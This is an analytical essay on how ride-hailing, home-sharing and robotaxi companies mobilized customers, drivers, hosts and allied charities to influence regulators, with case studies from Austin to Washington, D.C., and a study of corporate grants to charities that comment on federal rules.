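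Uber and Lyft shut down in Austin within two days. Valdez notes that Uber had also threatened to shut down in Houston, a much bigger market, but stayed.

The city's victory lasted about a year, until Governor Greg Abbott signed a Texas law in May 2017 that moved ride-hailing regulation from cities to the state. The law required background checks but not fingerprints, and the companies returned to Austin at once. Neither the 65,000 signatures nor the vote had settled the matter, because the state could overrule the city.

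### Drivers as petitioners in California

California had both customer and driver campaigns. In 2014 Uber asked its customers to oppose AB 2293, a state bill on insurance for ride-hailing drivers. The legislature softened the bill and passed it.

In 2019 Uber and Lyft turned to their drivers, urging them to tell lawmakers that a bill called AB5 would take away their flexible hours. The bill made it much harder for companies to treat workers as independent contractors, who lack most of the rights of employees. The legislature passed it, and in 2020 the companies took the issue to voters with Proposition 22, which passed and exempted platform workers from the law (Gerstein and Gong 2022, *The Growing Role of Localities in the United States*). Before the vote, Uber ran ads in its app urging riders to vote yes, with a button to read what was "at stake", according to Columbia Business School.

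Drivers' messages need more careful reading than riders'. A rider can ignore Uber's request without losing anything, but a driver depends on Uber for work, and the company sets the fares and can shut off the driver's account. Many drivers sincerely wanted to remain contractors, especially those who drove a few hours a week around another job. Full-time drivers had more to gain from overtime pay and a minimum wage, and a count of driver emails doesn't show how many came from each group.

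Drivers who wanted to organize against Uber had no contact list like the company's. Collier, Dubal and Carter (2017), in *Labor Platforms and Gig Work*, found that most protests against Uber were small, often with fewer than 30 people. The largest brought out more than 1,000 drivers in New York in the fall of 2014, after Uber cut fares and began requiring drivers of its premium cars to accept cheaper trips. Uber dropped the new requirement but kept the fare cuts. In San Francisco, drivers called a boycott for the 2016 Super Bowl, but many other drivers seem never to have heard of it. Those who had heard of it had a reason to keep driving, because the app raises prices when drivers are scarce.

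So an official who judged drivers' opinions by turnout could have got one answer when Uber did the inviting and another when it didn't.

### What happened to state laws

The fights in New York and Austin are famous because they were unusually fierce. Wen and colleagues looked for a pattern across all 50 states. For each state and each year from 2012, when Uber launched its cheaper UberX service, to 2019, they recorded whether ride-hailing companies had asked users to sign an online petition to the state government. The companies had done so in about one in ten of these 400 state-years, and Uber organized all the campaigns.

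The study has two outcomes. One is when a state passed its first law allowing ride-hailing. The other is how many of four rules protecting passengers it had adopted:

- insurance above the level that the companies had agreed with insurers in March 2015
- fingerprint checks
- an extra license for drivers
- yearly vehicle inspections by a third party

Taxi companies wanted all four, and the ride-hailing companies opposed them.

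For comparison, the researchers measured lobbying by the share of a state's registered lobbyists who worked for ride-hailing companies.

| Outcome | With a user campaign | With more lobbying (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of legalization | More than four times as high | Almost 50% higher |
| Number of passenger-protection rules | Over 75% higher | 20% lower |

Both methods went along with faster legalization, but customers' help came with stricter rules, and lobbyists' help came with looser ones.

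By 2019, 49 states had legalized ride-hailing, so the first row mostly reflects how soon they did it. Campaigns may have sped up these laws, but they can hardly have changed whether most states passed one. The average score for protective rules was 0.83 out of four, and 75% more than that is about 1.45, so the typical difference was less than one extra rule.

These results are hard to interpret mainly because Uber did not choose states at random. It presumably asked for help where it expected trouble, and those states might have passed strict rules anyway. Wen and colleagues addressed this with a control function. They first predicted where Uber would run a campaign, using each state's characteristics and an *instrument*, an outside variable that should affect Uber's choice but not the laws themselves. The difference between the prediction and what Uber did reflects everything else behind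 its choice, including factors the researchers could not measure. They added that difference to the main equation to hold those factors constant.

They used protests by Airbnb hosts as an instrumental variable. Airbnb and Uber grew at the same time in the same big cities, and both faced bans from about the same year. But Airbnb was fighting over different bills before different legislative committees, so its hosts' protests should not have directly changed ride-hailing law.

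That last step is the weak one, because a state whose politicians were paying close attention to technology platforms might have had both more Airbnb protests and quicker, stricter ride-hailing laws, without either causing the other. The researchers acknowledge that the two industries' results may be connected and say they therefore "do not make causal claims".

Another problem is that Uber had the most reason to collect signatures when a bill was already advancing, and a new law was then more likely whether or not anyone signed. A petition may also be a sign of a larger campaign, with advertising and public events that the study does not measure separately. The number of signatures predicted neither outcome, as one would expect if the petition was mainly a sign of such a campaign. But the counts came from archived web pages and rounded figures in the press, so they may have been too inaccurate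 to show a relationship.

If Uber's appeals to customers did lead to stricter rules, the reason may be that they drew attention to passengers, whom legislators could help by passing rules Uber did not want. Wen and colleagues found signs that the effect was larger in closely divided legislatures, where members have more reason to worry about voters, and in states with more news stories about assaults and crashes involving ride-hailing. In a 2016 survey, 76% of users thought that insurance, driver registration and identification plates on cars were essential to safety.

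The researchers also tested whether the companies had accepted stricter rules in exchange for legal status. The evidence suggested they had not, since the association held for rules that states passed after legalization.

Customers may also have asked for stricter regulation themselves. Campaigns that let people personalize their messages were associated with stricter regulation, while campaigns with fixed text showed no clear link to it. This is suggestive, but the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance, and the researchers could not see what customers wrote.

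Uber's campaigns peaked in 2015 and then fell sharply, while the number of its lobbyists kept rising. Wen and colleagues think the company may have learned that mobilizing users had drawbacks. It may also have had less to petition for, because more states had passed laws.

### How Airbnb picked its hosts

Airbnb tried to control its supporters much more closely. *The Airbnb 'Movement' for Deregulation* (Yates, 2021) draws on interviews with 21 of the company's former public policy staff, who had worked in 14 countries. Most had been community organizers. Their job was to build "Home Sharing Clubs", groups of hosts who would speak up for rules Airbnb liked.

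The model came partly from San Francisco, where Airbnb helped defeat Proposition F in 2015. Its team said it had made 32,000 calls to the city's 6,500 hosts, and several hundred hosts agreed to attend protests and hearings. Afterward the company's head of policy, Chris Lehane, announced plans for 100 clubs. Airbnb later claimed more than 400 clubs worldwide with 3,000 members, an average of seven or eight people per club.

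To recruit hosts, an organizer phoned people from a list covering one part of a city and listened for a good story. The ideal host had one listing and needed the money. Organizers welcomed artists, small business owners, and people who had lost a job or had a health problem. They did not want landlords with several properties, and one organizer from southern Europe said, "My mission was actually to keep them away."

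Promising hosts then went through what staff called the "three date" model. The first meeting was a friendly lunch at the office, with no requests. The second was at the host's home or a nearby café, where they talked about family, work and whether the host could make ends meet. Staff increased their requests gradually, so a host might sign a petition, then attend an event, write to a politician and finally testify at a hearing.

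Before important hearings, Airbnb staff edited hosts' stories and rehearsed them, sometimes with colleagues who had flown in from other cities. They also made signs and chartered buses. One organizer who wore her Airbnb T-shirt to a protest had to change it because the company didn't want people to know its employees were there.

These hosts were real people describing their own lives, and most probably believed what they said, but Airbnb was still astroturfing by hiding its staff's involvement. It called the clubs "independent, host-led local organizations", and some former staff thought officials did not realize how much the company was doing for the clubs.

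The selection of speakers would be a problem even with full disclosure, because officials at a hearing can ask who paid for the speakers' bus but can't question landlords who weren't invited. If a council hears from ten people who each rent out a spare room to pay the mortgage, it will get the wrong idea of the business even if all ten are telling the truth. Yates cites an estimate that single rooms made up about 8% of Airbnb's listings worldwide, while 59% were professional offers.

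Even so, Airbnb could not always keep its supporters to its message. Many people who rented out a room wanted tougher rules for landlords with many properties, who brought in much of Airbnb's revenue. A speaker whom one club brought to a council meeting claimed to do everything by the book, "unlike these people who own fifteen properties". The organizer who recalled this also once drew about 200 hosts to an event meant for 15. It got out of hand because, by her estimate, 30% of the hosts' anger was at Airbnb rather than city hall. Wen and colleagues suspect that some of Uber's customers departed from its message in a similar way.

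Interviews with 21 former employees can't show how typical these practices were, and people who have left a company may be more willing to criticize it. Yates also had editing and support from Ethical Consumer, a British campaigning magazine. However, several interviewees thought the clubs had increased participation in local politics, and some preferred them to ordinary lobbying.

### Whose victory was it?

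Critics of the ride-hailing campaigns see them as corporate power in disguise. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and the National Employment Law Project (NELP), which campaigns for workers' rights, published reports attacking Uber's political methods. In the subtitle of a 2018 report, NELP and the Partnership for Working Families accused the companies of using their power to "buy, bully, and bamboozle" their way to deregulation. NELP also counted 370 Uber lobbyists in 44 states in 2016, and found that Uber and Lyft together had more lobbyists than Amazon, Microsoft and Walmart combined. In the critics' view, the customers made a very expensive operation look friendly and acted on whatever the company chose to tell them.

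The reply is that riders had a real complaint, which officials had ignored for years. Unlike taxi companies, people who couldn't get a taxi had no organized voice in local government. In Dissent's *When Uber Came to Town*, interviewees described taxi service in Washington, D.C., as racist and resistant to change. New Yorkers outside Manhattan could have said much the same. If it took an app to get these people to write to a politician, it is hard to see why their letters should count for less than a taxi owner's.

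Both sides have a point, because the messages contained more than one request. Thousands of messages from riders are decent evidence that riders want the service to stay legal, but poor evidence that they want less insurance or no fingerprint checks. The survey of users suggests that many wanted more protection than the companies did.

It is also unclear how much of Uber's success came from its customers. In *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018) describe an elite-driven process they call "challenger capture", in which a newcomer ignored the existing rules and then largely got new ones it could accept. In their account, customers and drivers had no power of their own and depended on Uber or its opponents to take up their cause. Uber did so when it needed terms that would let it keep operating.

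Austin fits this account well. The companies lost in the city council and in the public vote, then got what they wanted from the state legislature. Wen and colleagues report that when the companies sought legal status, they nearly always bypassed cities and pursued statewide laws that overrode local ones. Lobbyists were also the ones associated with looser rules.

Valdez gives customers a larger role. She argues that Uber has "infrastructural power" because riders, drivers, businesses and public agencies rely on it. Uber could build this power only where existing rules let it grow, as they did in New York. In Madrid, a court shut down Uber's original service in 2014, and after the company returned with licensed drivers it never got more than 10% of the market. In Berlin, it ended up mostly as an app for booking ordinary taxis. Uber lobbied and looked for allies in both cities but failed to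 get the rules loosened, so mobilizing customers may achieve little until a company has many of them.

This theory fits opposite outcomes too easily. We can attribute Uber's 2015 win in New York to how many people relied on it, and its 2018 loss to the city turning that reliance against it. Both explanations may be true, but nobody could have used the theory in 2017 to predict the cap.

Customers could also help Uber without sending any emails. Officials in Washington told Dissent that local policymakers were "nervous about crossing these companies", and one complained that Uber had made the administration look like dinosaurs. Lobbyists for a popular service could rely on that nervousness in any meeting, so it is very hard to separate the customers' influence from the lobbyists'.

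## Scripted testimony and form letters for self-driving cars

When robotaxi companies first needed public support, they had fewer customers to ask for help than Uber did. In August 2023, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Cruise, then owned by General Motors, had about 550 driverless cars between them in San Francisco. More than 100,000 people were on Waymo's waiting list. Many of the people who could speak up for the companies were therefore still hoping to become regular riders.

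### The San Francisco hearing of August 2023

Cruise and Waymo wanted the California Public Utilities Commission to lift limits on their paid rides. Cruise could charge only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. in certain areas, and Waymo could charge only when a driver was in the car. Two resolutions would let them charge at any hour, anywhere in the city, with as many cars as they liked. The commission had published a draft in May that approved Cruise's request without changes, according to San Francisco's later application for a rehearing (2023). The people who came to speak on August 10 were responding to a decision that had already been drafted, although the commission had put off the vote for months.

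At least 150 people signed up to speak in person and another 80 remotely, SFist (2023) reported that day. SFist didn't know how many speakers were on each side. Public comment lasted six and a half hours, according to Mission Local (2023).

Local News Matters (2023) reported that supporters rallied on the commission's steps in yellow T-shirts reading "Safer Roads for All", the name of a campaign by Waymo and its partners. They then packed the auditorium, where blind speakers said Uber drivers had refused them rides because of their guide dogs and described harassment on public transportation. Leaders of disability and older people's groups, including United Cerebral Palsy and the LightHouse for the Blind, backed the cars in an open letter.

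Unions spoke on both sides. Local 6 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers and Local 87 of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), a janitors' local, supported the expansion. Both had signed agreements with Cruise, which was to employ "dozens of workers" to build and staff its charging sites. Many more unions opposed the expansion, including the Teamsters and another SEIU local, 1021.

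Taxi drivers protested on the other side of the steps with a mural of a dog that a Waymo car had killed in June. San Francisco's entire Board of Supervisors also opposed the expansion. The opponents' most specific evidence came from city officials, who had presented much of it to commissioners at a separate meeting on August 7. Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson said her staff had written 55 reports of driverless cars getting in their way. Cars had blocked fire stations, made fire engines go around the block, and touched or nearly touched hoses. The city had logged almost 600 incidents of all kinds in a year. Cruise told the commissioners that when it had to send someone to retrieve a stopped car, this took 14 minutes on average, and Nicholson pointed out that a fire can double in size in one minute.

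The commission approved both resolutions by three votes to one. John Reynolds, who voted yes, had been Cruise's lawyer until 2021, but the law had barred him from voting on its business for only a year. He criticized opponents' "anecdotal data analysis lacking sufficient rigor", but the same criticism would apply to the riders' stories. Genevieve Shiroma, who voted no, wanted to wait until November 1 so that the companies could explain how they would keep their cars out of emergency scenes.

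### The blind federation's email

A mailing list archive shows how one supporting group prepared for the hearing. Tim Elder, president of the National Federation of the Blind of California, emailed members six days before the hearing and forwarded the message the evening before it. Elder (2023), in *Advocacy Opportunity to Ride in Autonomous Vehicle in San Francisco August 10*, told them they could speak in person, speak by phone or send a written comment. He explained that the companies needed revenue and market share in San Francisco before they could expand to Los Angeles and beyond.

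Elder told speakers to practice, to keep to 20 or 30 seconds and to adapt the text to their own lives. The email included a sample speech by a "Pat Johnson" and an outline with blanks for the speaker's name, years in the city, neighborhood, time spent riding with Cruise and a personal benefit. Speakers could then add any of five options, which ran roughly as follows:

- I am blind and can't drive, and I have been waiting for Waymo's service for years.
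- The cars already drive much more safely than the people around me, and I don't want to wait any longer.
- I feel safer going home from work late at night in one of these cars than with a stranger.
- Please approve both applications as soon as possible, so that more people can benefit.
- Your own draft says that Waymo has helped seniors and blind people get around.

Only the first and last of these mention blindness. A member who had never ridden in a robotaxi could not truthfully use the one about going home from work. The outline also switches between Cruise and Waymo from one line to the next. It looks as though somebody assembled it from text meant for riders in general, possibly from a company. But Elder could also have written it himself or borrowed it from another supporter, and it isn't clear from the email who wrote it.

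Elder asked members who used white canes to keep them extended and lean them on a shoulder, whether they were speaking or in the audience. "We want to remain very visible," he wrote. It is hard to object to this way of drawing attention to a true and relevant fact.

The email also offered an incentive, but only to members who came in person with the group, where commissioners could see them. They would have "an opportunity to get off the beta wait list" and take a ride. Waymo's list had 100,000 people on it, which made the offer valuable. The federation didn't control either company's list, so at least one of the companies had presumably agreed to the offer. That makes the offer better evidence of cooperation with the companies than anything in the script.

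The offer of an early ride is still poor evidence that the speakers were insincere. The actors in New Orleans received fees they could use whatever they thought of a power plant, but an early robotaxi ride appeals mainly to people who want to use robotaxis and so already had a reason to support the expansion. The offer probably brought out some supporters who would otherwise have stayed home, so a commissioner who knew about it could have believed every speaker and still given less weight to how many there were.

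The script left out the offer and the federation's name. Someone who followed it word for word would have sounded like a resident who had come alone. Elder's instructions did tell callers they would have to state their "name and/or organization". A speaker who named the federation would have made its role clear, but the commissioners still would not have known about the ride.

### Disabled critics and the end of Cruise's permits

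Some disabled people opposed the expansion because they feared they couldn't get help, or get out of the car, if something went wrong during a ride, according to Local News Matters. In its rehearing application, San Francisco also cited letters from Senior and Disability Action, the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund and the California Council of the Blind, and comments from several individuals. Some commenters were interested in using the cars but worried about the lack of accessibility rules, or doubted that the cars could recognize disabled pedestrians.

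People disagreed partly because they had different needs. Many blind people can get into an ordinary car, but someone in a heavy power wheelchair can't, and Cruise wasn't required to provide vehicles that could carry such a wheelchair. Even the supporters' open letter asked for a wheelchair-accessible model. The people with white canes in the auditorium gave the commissioners good evidence of what some blind riders wanted, but no evidence about wheelchair users.

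In its September application, San Francisco argued that the commission had used an informal process that produced too thin a record. It also objected that the commission had set no conditions on Cruise despite the evidence about emergencies. One week after the vote, before the city applied, a Cruise car had collided with a fire department vehicle that was responding to a call.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On October 24 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe and that the company had misrepresented information about them. The utilities commission suspended Cruise's passenger permit too. If the other commissioners had accepted Shiroma's date, they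 would have voted eight days after the department's suspension. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, while Waymo kept its permits and expanded.

The riders who spoke for Cruise described, perhaps accurately, what the service was like when it worked, and the crash doesn't discredit them. But the hardest question before the commission was how the cars handled unusual situations, and the fire department's reports were much better evidence on that than testimony from any number of riders.

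Some of the unions have since gone beyond public comment. The Service Employees International Union's *Appendix to Complaint* (2026) records that its California council and three of its locals, including 1021, filed a formal complaint against Waymo with the commission in March 2026. As parties to a case, they have a stronger claim to an answer than someone who speaks for 30 seconds during public comment.

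### Waymo's letters to Washington officials

By early 2026 Waymo was carrying passengers in ten cities, but in Washington, D.C., it could only test its cars. The District requires an operator behind the wheel during all testing, according to the city transportation department's page *Autonomous Vehicles (AVs) in the District*. After more than a year of lobbying for new rules, Waymo emailed residents asking them to press their officials, WIRED reported in *Waymo Asks the DC Public to Pressure Their City Officials*.

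The email came with a letter that residents could send as written or edit. According to Briefly's summary of the WIRED article, it was written in the voice of a resident who had seen Waymo's cars around their neighborhood over the past year and was excited about better accessibility and fewer crashes. Waymo encouraged people to use their own words, and only District residents could take part. By Waymo's count, 1,500 people contacted officials in the first 90 minutes.

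Waymo got somewhat fewer messages by limiting the campaign to residents, since many people who work in Washington live in Maryland or Virginia, but council members knew that the messages came from people they represented. The advice to use one's own words also made sense, because a council member learns more from a resident's own reasons than from another copy of Waymo's. That advice made the campaign harder to recognize from any single letter, but Waymo didn't hide the campaign, which it had announced by email.

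The 1,500 letters are impressive mainly for how quickly they arrived. They came from about 0.2% of the District's population, and they show that Waymo had a responsive mailing list but not how other residents felt. People who sent the letter unedited were also vouching for an observation that Waymo had written. Most of them had probably seen the cars, but an official could not treat 1,500 identical sentences as 1,500 separate sightings.

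The letter also did little to address the council's stated reason for waiting. The transportation department had not delivered a study, due in the fall of 2022, of how to accommodate driverless cars safely. Council member Charles Allen wanted to see the study first, according to Axios' *Scoop*, and blamed Mayor Muriel Bowser for not issuing permits for the next phase of testing. "It's not us," an official in Bowser's administration told Axios.

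Residents' support couldn't replace a safety study, but it could embarrass those responsible for a late one. In *What's blocking Waymo in DC and how can we fix it?*, a supporter's account of the delay, Masley cited the 1,500 contacts, two Washington Post editorials and Waymo's spending on lobbyists as signs that political pressure on the department was higher than ever. The lobbying spending included retainers of $10,000 a month to each of two firms, one founded by a former council member. A separate newsletter, imajority's *Why Not DC*, urged readers to tell their council members that they wanted driverless cars. Because officials heard from supporters through several channels at once, it was hard to tell which, if any, had an effect.

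A bill to legalize driverless cars was before the DC Council by July 2026, and several unions were urging council members to slow down, according to WTOP News' *Future of driverless vehicles, robotaxis to be debated by DC Council* (2026). The bill's author, Kenyan McDuffie, had run for mayor against Janeese Lewis George, who had a prominent union's endorsement and doubted that the city was ready. By October Lewis George was the presumptive next mayor. *JLG* (2026), by the neighborhood blogger Prince Of Petworth, quotes a post in which she wrote that "rushing the legalization of autonomous vehicles is irresponsible" when AI was likely to displace workers.

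On November 12 the council's transportation committee voted the bill down (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026) describes a debate over job losses as well as public safety. The District therefore still allows only testing with an operator behind the wheel. Waymo's letter had made a case about access and crashes, which did little to address a council member's worries about drivers' jobs. Uber's customers had the same problem in New York in 2018, when the debate turned to drivers' pay.

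### Drivers and unions organize against Waymo

Ride-hailing drivers had struggled to organize against Uber because they had no good way to reach one another. By 2025, unions were helping bring them to hearings about robotaxis. The drivers also had more at stake, since a robotaxi company could operate without drivers.

In Boston, a proposed ordinance would require a public study, an advisory board and a "human safety operator" in every driverless car. Councilors had expressed deep skepticism about the technology at a hearing earlier in 2025. *'Attack on our way of life'* (Cristantiello, 2025) describes a later hearing, in October. A new coalition, Labor United Against Waymo, led the opposition, and drivers filled the chamber. Abby O'Brien, a paramedic and member of the Teamsters, feared that a car stalled in the road could delay an ambulance. Alfred Potter, a ride-hailing driver, described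 taking a 90-year-old passenger home from a hospital and stopping to help him find somewhere to relieve himself.

Waymo brought the same kinds of allies as in San Francisco. Its regional policy head, Matthew Walsh, called the ordinance an "unprecedented ban" and testified alongside the head of the Carroll Center for the Blind. The Massachusetts branches of the National Federation of the Blind and Mothers Against Drunk Driving also spoke in favor of the cars.

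The union side deserves the same scrutiny as the speakers in yellow T-shirts. O'Brien belonged to a union with a strong interest in driving jobs, but she also knew about ambulances, and a councilor should have considered both. Potter's story shows that a good driver can do things a robotaxi can't, but not how often passengers get a driver like him. The blind speakers had described drivers who refused to take them.

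Both sides' testimony may have had little effect. Some councilors had joined union leaders at a rally outside City Hall before the hearing began. The council took no vote, and the ordinance was still a proposal in March 2026, according to Axios' *Why Waymo could face roadblocks* (2026).

In New York, opponents won without a big public hearing. Governor Kathy Hochul's January 2026 budget plan included a proposal to let companies apply to run driverless services outside New York City. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents more than 20,000 drivers, opposed it. Its executive director, Bhairavi Desai, argued that drivers who lost work upstate would come to the city to find it. Hochul withdrew the proposal in February. Her spokesman said conversations with "stakeholders, including in the Legislature" had made it clear that the proposal lacked support, according to TTNews' *New York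 Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026).

Waymo replied that it heard from thousands of New Yorkers who had used its cars elsewhere and wanted them at home. There may well be many such people, but most of them presumably didn't know that a line in a budget plan was at risk, while the Alliance was watching it closely.

Waymo sent only written testimony to a Philadelphia council hearing in May 2026, according to WHYY's *Philadelphia officials question city's lack of power over driverless cars* (2026). This angered council members who had questions about hacking, cameras and emergency access. About 100 people rallied outside City Hall before the hearing. Mustafa Toure, a full-time driver, told the council he didn't want to be "replaced by a software update". One Waymo rider described being stuck in a car that had frozen while traffic sped past.

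Waymo risked little by skipping the hearing because the council had almost no power over it. Pennsylvania law makes the state transportation department the sole regulator of driverless cars, as PhillyVoice's *Waymo is a no-show at City Council hearing* (2026) explains. The department only has to make sure the city gets ten days' notice before a driverless service begins. "Relitigating this decision in the City Council ignores the law," a Waymo spokesman said. He had a point about the law, but Waymo's absence meant that the council could not question the company in public and that residents who wanted the service went without their best-informed advocate.

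The closest contest was in Minneapolis, where an ordinance would have required companies to get a city license and have a paid, licensed driver behind the wheel of every robotaxi. Waymo called this "a de facto ban" in MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026). Drivers had an organizing committee, and several drivers spoke at a public hearing on September 22.

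Not all the speakers at that hearing could be classed simply as workers or riders. MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026) quotes Justin Salisbury, a blind resident whose drivers sometimes canceled at the last moment. He said he might choose a driverless car if he could. It also quotes a Tesla owner who used her car's self-driving features most of the time but said the car had once tried to drive her into a 15-foot ditch. Both described their own experience, but the ditch story was weak evidence about Waymo because it involved a different company's system.

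The council approved the ordinance on October 1. The next day, Mayor Jacob Frey explained in an interview why he was vetoing it (Longworth, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*, 2026). His office had already called the ordinance "a back door ban" and "bait" for the state to overrule the city (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday*, 2026). Texas had overruled Austin in 2017. On October 15 the council tried to override the veto but got only seven of the nine votes it needed (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*, 2026). Supporters said they would try again.

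### Did turnout predict the result?

| Place | Who decided | Organized support for the cars | Organized opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, August 2023 | Appointed state commission | Yellow-shirt campaign, blind groups, two union locals | Taxi drivers, most unions that spoke, city agencies | Expansion approved, 3–1 |
| Boston, October 2025 | Elected council | Waymo, blind groups, Mothers Against Drunk Driving | Union coalition, drivers | No vote on the restrictions |
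| New York State, February 2026 | Governor and legislature | Waymo | Taxi Workers Alliance | Governor withdrew the plan |
| Philadelphia, May 2026 | State transportation department | Written testimony from Waymo | Unions and drivers, about 100 at a rally | Council could not stop the cars |
| Minneapolis, October 2026 | Elected council and mayor | Waymo | Drivers' committee | Restrictions passed, then vetoed |
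| Washington, D.C., November 2026 | Elected council | 1,500 letters and calls by Waymo's count, paid lobbyists | Unions | Legalization failed in committee |

Turnout was a poor guide to the outcome in these cases. Almost everyone who spoke at Philadelphia's hearing was an opponent, but they couldn't stop anything. Opponents in New York got what they wanted through private conversations. In San Francisco, both sides turned out in large numbers, and the commission adopted essentially what it had drafted in May. None of the hearings produced a reliable count of speakers on each side, so even a strong relationship between turnout and outcome would be hard to see.

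Existing law explains more, because it determined what happened if officials did nothing. In New York and Washington the law already required a human operator, so the unions only had to stop a change. In Minneapolis the law was unclear, and the drivers' allies had to pass an ordinance and then find nine votes to save it. They got seven and lost, though similar support might have been enough to block a legalization bill. California is an exception, since Waymo and Cruise needed new permission and got it. But its commissioners didn't have to run for election, and San Francisco's elected officials had no vote on the resolutions.

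Public opinion may also have affected the turnout and the decisions. In research from the University of California, San Diego, cited by Axios, 85% of respondents said driverless cars would put ride-hailing and delivery drivers out of work, and they worried about this more than about safety. An elected official who knew that might have been wary of Waymo even if no driver had come to a hearing. But people can expect job losses and still want the cars, so the figure doesn't show that most would support a ban.

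The six disputes in the table are also a biased sample, because the table leaves out places where Waymo started with little argument. Waymo was operating commercially in 11 metropolitan areas by May 2026. Unions probably look stronger in the table than they would in a full list of the cities where Waymo sought to operate.

### Federal proceedings on driverless cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, sets safety standards for the vehicles themselves. A robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption from standards written for cars with drivers, and NHTSA must take public comment before granting one. By August 2026, NHTSA had cleared Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to deploy 5,000 vehicles and charge for rides, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Jacks Up Lobbying in Washington DC* (2026).

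A script like the blind federation's would be less useful in an exemption docket than at a hearing. The agency has to decide whether an exemption is in the public interest and, usually, whether the vehicle would be as safe as one that meets the standard. Riders' accounts can help with the first question, but even a large number of them can't replace crash tests as evidence of safety. A company might still organize such comments to impress the politicians who oversee the agency.

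A federal exemption doesn't give a company permission to carry passengers in a particular city. To run a driverless service in Washington, Zoox would still have to persuade the District's council to change the law, and the same council turned down the bill Waymo wanted.

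## Allied organizations and hidden funding

A center for blind people and Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) spoke in support of Waymo at Boston's hearing on robotaxis. Both were allied groups, meaning separate organizations that support a company's position, whether or not it funds them.

Companies want charities' support because officials discount what a company says about its own business. A charity's leaders can't keep its surplus for themselves, so they have less reason to mislead. Charities also often want things that cost companies money, so their agreement with a company is more informative. If an environmental group and a refinery both call a pollution rule too strict, the agency learns more from the group's letter.

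A diverse coalition also seems to help. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), a study of corporate giving and federal comments, cites research on Congress that found committees were more likely to take up bills backed by diverse interests. The research found no such link for coalition size or members' campaign donations.

A charity and a company may take the same position because they share an interest, because they have a public partnership, or because the company gives the charity money that officials can't see. These reasons overlap, since a company is most likely to fund groups that already like what it does. The charity's letter to officials may look the same in every case.

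Some companies have privately acknowledged the value of hiding their role in advocacy. Bertrand and colleagues quote a leaked 2010 email about outside advocates for Roundup, Monsanto's weedkiller. An executive wrote that the key was "keeping Monsanto in the background", because people would find the information less credible if they knew the company was behind it.

### Following corporate grants into federal dockets

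Many large US companies give to charity through their own foundations. These foundations must list every grant over $5,000 on a public tax return, which gives the recipient's name and location but not its tax number. Bertrand and colleagues matched these names to the organizations that commented on Regulations.gov between 2003 and 2016. They identified 892 large companies that had commented on federal rules, 532 of which had foundations, and about 11,000 charities that had both received a grant and commented.

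An official who wanted to know who funded a charity would have to do the same search by hand. The researchers call such grants "virtually undetectable" by private citizens and civil servants who lack detailed data, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Bertrand teaches. Gifts that companies make directly, rather than through a foundation, are even harder to trace, and the study excludes them.

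In an average year from 2008 to 2014, the companies filed about 1,460 comments, and charities filed about 650 on rules where a company that had given them money that year or the year before also commented. The companies' foundations gave about $251 million a year to charities that had commented on the same rules as their donors. By the researchers' rough estimate, that was equal to 47% of what the companies spent lobbying the agencies in the study. Most of the $251 million presumably paid for ordinary charitable work, since the figure counts every grant to such a charity.

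A company and a charity it funds may comment on the same rule because they share an interest in it, not because of the funding. A drug company and the health charities its foundation supports, for example, both comment on health rules with or without a recent grant. The study therefore compared each company and charity with the same pair in other years. After a recent grant, the chance that both would comment on the same rule was 0.133 percentage points higher, a 76% increase relative to the average of 0.175% a year across all possible pairs. The increase was 46% after also accounting for how active each company and each charity was in a given year.

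These percentages sound bigger than they are, because most of the 11,000 charities had no connection to most of the companies. Judging by the raw gap in the study, company-charity pairs with a recent grant commented together about 1.3% of the time, so an extra 0.133 percentage points is an increase of roughly a tenth.

The timing of the grants is more persuasive. In the strictest version of the test, grants made the year after a comment had no link to commenting together. If lasting common interests alone explained the pattern, those grants should have predicted commenting together about as well as earlier grants did.

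Bertrand and colleagues then compared the wording of the comments. They turned each comment into a list of numbers based on its words, giving more weight to words that few other comments used, and measured how closely the lists for a company and a charity matched. When they again compared each pair with itself, the two comments were more alike after a recent grant by 6.1% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely pairs vary. That is roughly enough to move a pair from being more alike than 50% of pairs to being more alike than 52%.

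That estimate is also statistically weak. It is significant only at the 10% level, meaning that a gap this large would turn up by chance as often as one time in ten if grants made no difference. A version that compared only companies and charities in the same sectors commenting to the same agency gave 3.2%, also significant only at the 10% level. A looser comparison, which accounted for each organization's habits but not for each pair's, gave 4.7%, with stronger statistical evidence.

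Two comments can use similar words and still disagree, so the researchers also scored how negative each comment sounded. Charities with recent grants were about as close to their donors in tone as other charities were, so it remains uncertain how much the similar wording reflected similar positions.

The last test examined the discussion of comments that an agency publishes with each final rule. When a company's recent grantee had also commented, the discussion was more similar to the company's comment than to those of other companies commenting on the same rule, by 16% of a standard deviation. Adjusting for each commenter's usual style reduced the figure to 11%. Agencies that regularly name commenters cited the company 33% more often in these cases, but the citation results were much weaker across all agencies, including those that rarely name anyone. Lobbying spending did not explain any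 of these results, although the researchers could not observe every contact between a company and an agency.

This evidence is limited because it comes from the agency's discussion of a rule, not the rule itself. An agency may describe a company's argument at length in order to reject it. Bertrand and colleagues did not measure changes to the regulations because legal wording differs too much from the wording of comments for their method to work.

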